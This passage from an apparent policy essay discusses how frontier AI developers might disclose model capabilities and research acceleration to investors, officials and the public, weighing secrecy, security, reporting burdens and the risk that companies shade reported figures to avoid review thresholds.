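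A listed company has to publish audited accounts and warn investors about serious risks, and it can face lawsuits if it misleads them. According to the lawyer John Coffee in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*, once the SEC has approved a company's disclosures, they limit its liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. This gives a company a strong incentive to disclose everything that might go wrong, although a long list of risks can make the important ones hard to find. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, so outsiders will know less about its finances than about Anthropic's.

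The filings have already revealed a delay in training. On 30 November Amodei wrote that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, to improve its security and the alignment of its models. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the Tech Trenches blog, reports that the section on risks to investors in Anthropic's 26 October prospectus had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the blogger believes there was a delay, but he notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the day training starts.

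Investors want to know whether a company will make money, which is a different question from whether it has too much power. A prospectus might describe replacing a million clerks as a market opportunity. Congress has also for years barred the SEC from requiring listed companies to disclose their political spending, though some publish it voluntarily.

### Telling selected officials

A report that is too sensitive for the public could still go to a few officials. Stix and colleagues recommend that developers write a system card before they start using a highly capable model internally, then share details of its abilities, test results and safety measures with cleared staff and relevant government agencies. They also want each company to have written rules about who may use the model, a team that monitors its use and a board that oversees the team. In return, governments might help companies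 with energy supplies and security. These recommendations are addressed to companies, so they would remain voluntary unless a legislature adopted them.

The proposal's main advantage is timing, because an official who learned of a model before the company used it for research could ask questions before the model helped build its successor. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research that makes future models more capable, and that Amodei wants Congress to make every leading developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's rule exempts safety research, and the company decides which projects qualify.

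Secret briefings can leave officials unable to act on what they learn. In July 2003 the Bush administration briefed Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, on a programme of warrantless surveillance. He couldn't discuss it with his staff or a lawyer. He sent Vice President Dick Cheney a handwritten letter expressing his concerns and kept a sealed copy. The programme continued, and the public learned about it from the *New York Times* in December 2005.

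Officials who received secret reports on AI models would need at least the power to consult their own experts, summon executives and delay a model. The reports should also go to more than one branch of government. In 2026 the Defense Department punished Anthropic for limiting the department's use of Claude. If an administration alone knew what every developer had built, it could use that knowledge to decide which company to pressure or which model to demand. A legislative committee with members of both parties would be less able to misuse the reports this way, but more likely to leak them.

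### Secrets, costs and reports that nobody uses

Companies object that disclosure would give away their research. McCandlish defended the redactions on these grounds in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's work would hurt the company commercially and "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would increase the dangers METR worries about. He acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

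He has a good reason to withhold the methods, but keeping the pace of research secret is much less useful. A rival that learned that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast would still have to work out how. Some disclosures are harder to decide. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within a year, and Anthropic redacted most of the analysis behind that finding. That analysis might well help a competitor, but it is also what a legislator would most need to judge what will happen next.

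Statistical agencies have long had to publish useful data without revealing individual companies' confidential figures. The US Census Bureau publishes only totals, and an employee who leaks a company's data can go to prison for up to five years. Because there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, a published total would reveal a great deal about each of them. Ranges would work better, for example a report that AI led between 20% and 30% of a company's research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes that companies share some measurements only with governments or auditors.

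Collecting this information creates a security risk. In 2015 the American government admitted that hackers had stolen records on 21.5 million people from the agency that handled security clearances. A file describing the hidden abilities of every leading model would also attract hackers. Officials can reduce the risk by collecting only evaluation results and leaving the models and their code on the developers' computers, where evaluators can inspect them.

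The burden of reporting is easy to exaggerate for companies of this size. California's main duties apply only above $500 million of revenue, and METR needed a small team and 11 weeks. The larger burden is on the time of people who are hard to replace. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers who, it believes, know more than anyone else there about measuring the acceleration. If California, New York, Illinois and the EU each asked them similar questions in a different format, they would have to do much more work without providing more information. A common form would avoid most of this duplication. A non-profit that publishes open-weight models would need a much lighter version.

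Publishing a number also changes how companies calculate it. Anthropic had told the public that its speed-up was below two, while an indicator in its private report pointed to 1.97. If a law required a review once the speed-up reached two, developers would have a strong reason to arrive at 1.9. Reporting a range, with an outside estimate beside the company's, would make that harder. Using several triggers would also help, because to avoid a review a company would have to understate the share of research led by AI, the gap between internal and released models, and the pace of progress all at once.

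Even an honestly reported trigger might not slow a company down. After OpenAI tightened the rules for its Astra model in August, the computing it gave to experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Computing for its other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. If a regulator restricted one model because of a worrying report, researchers could move to another, so the report would have to cover all of a developer's computing.
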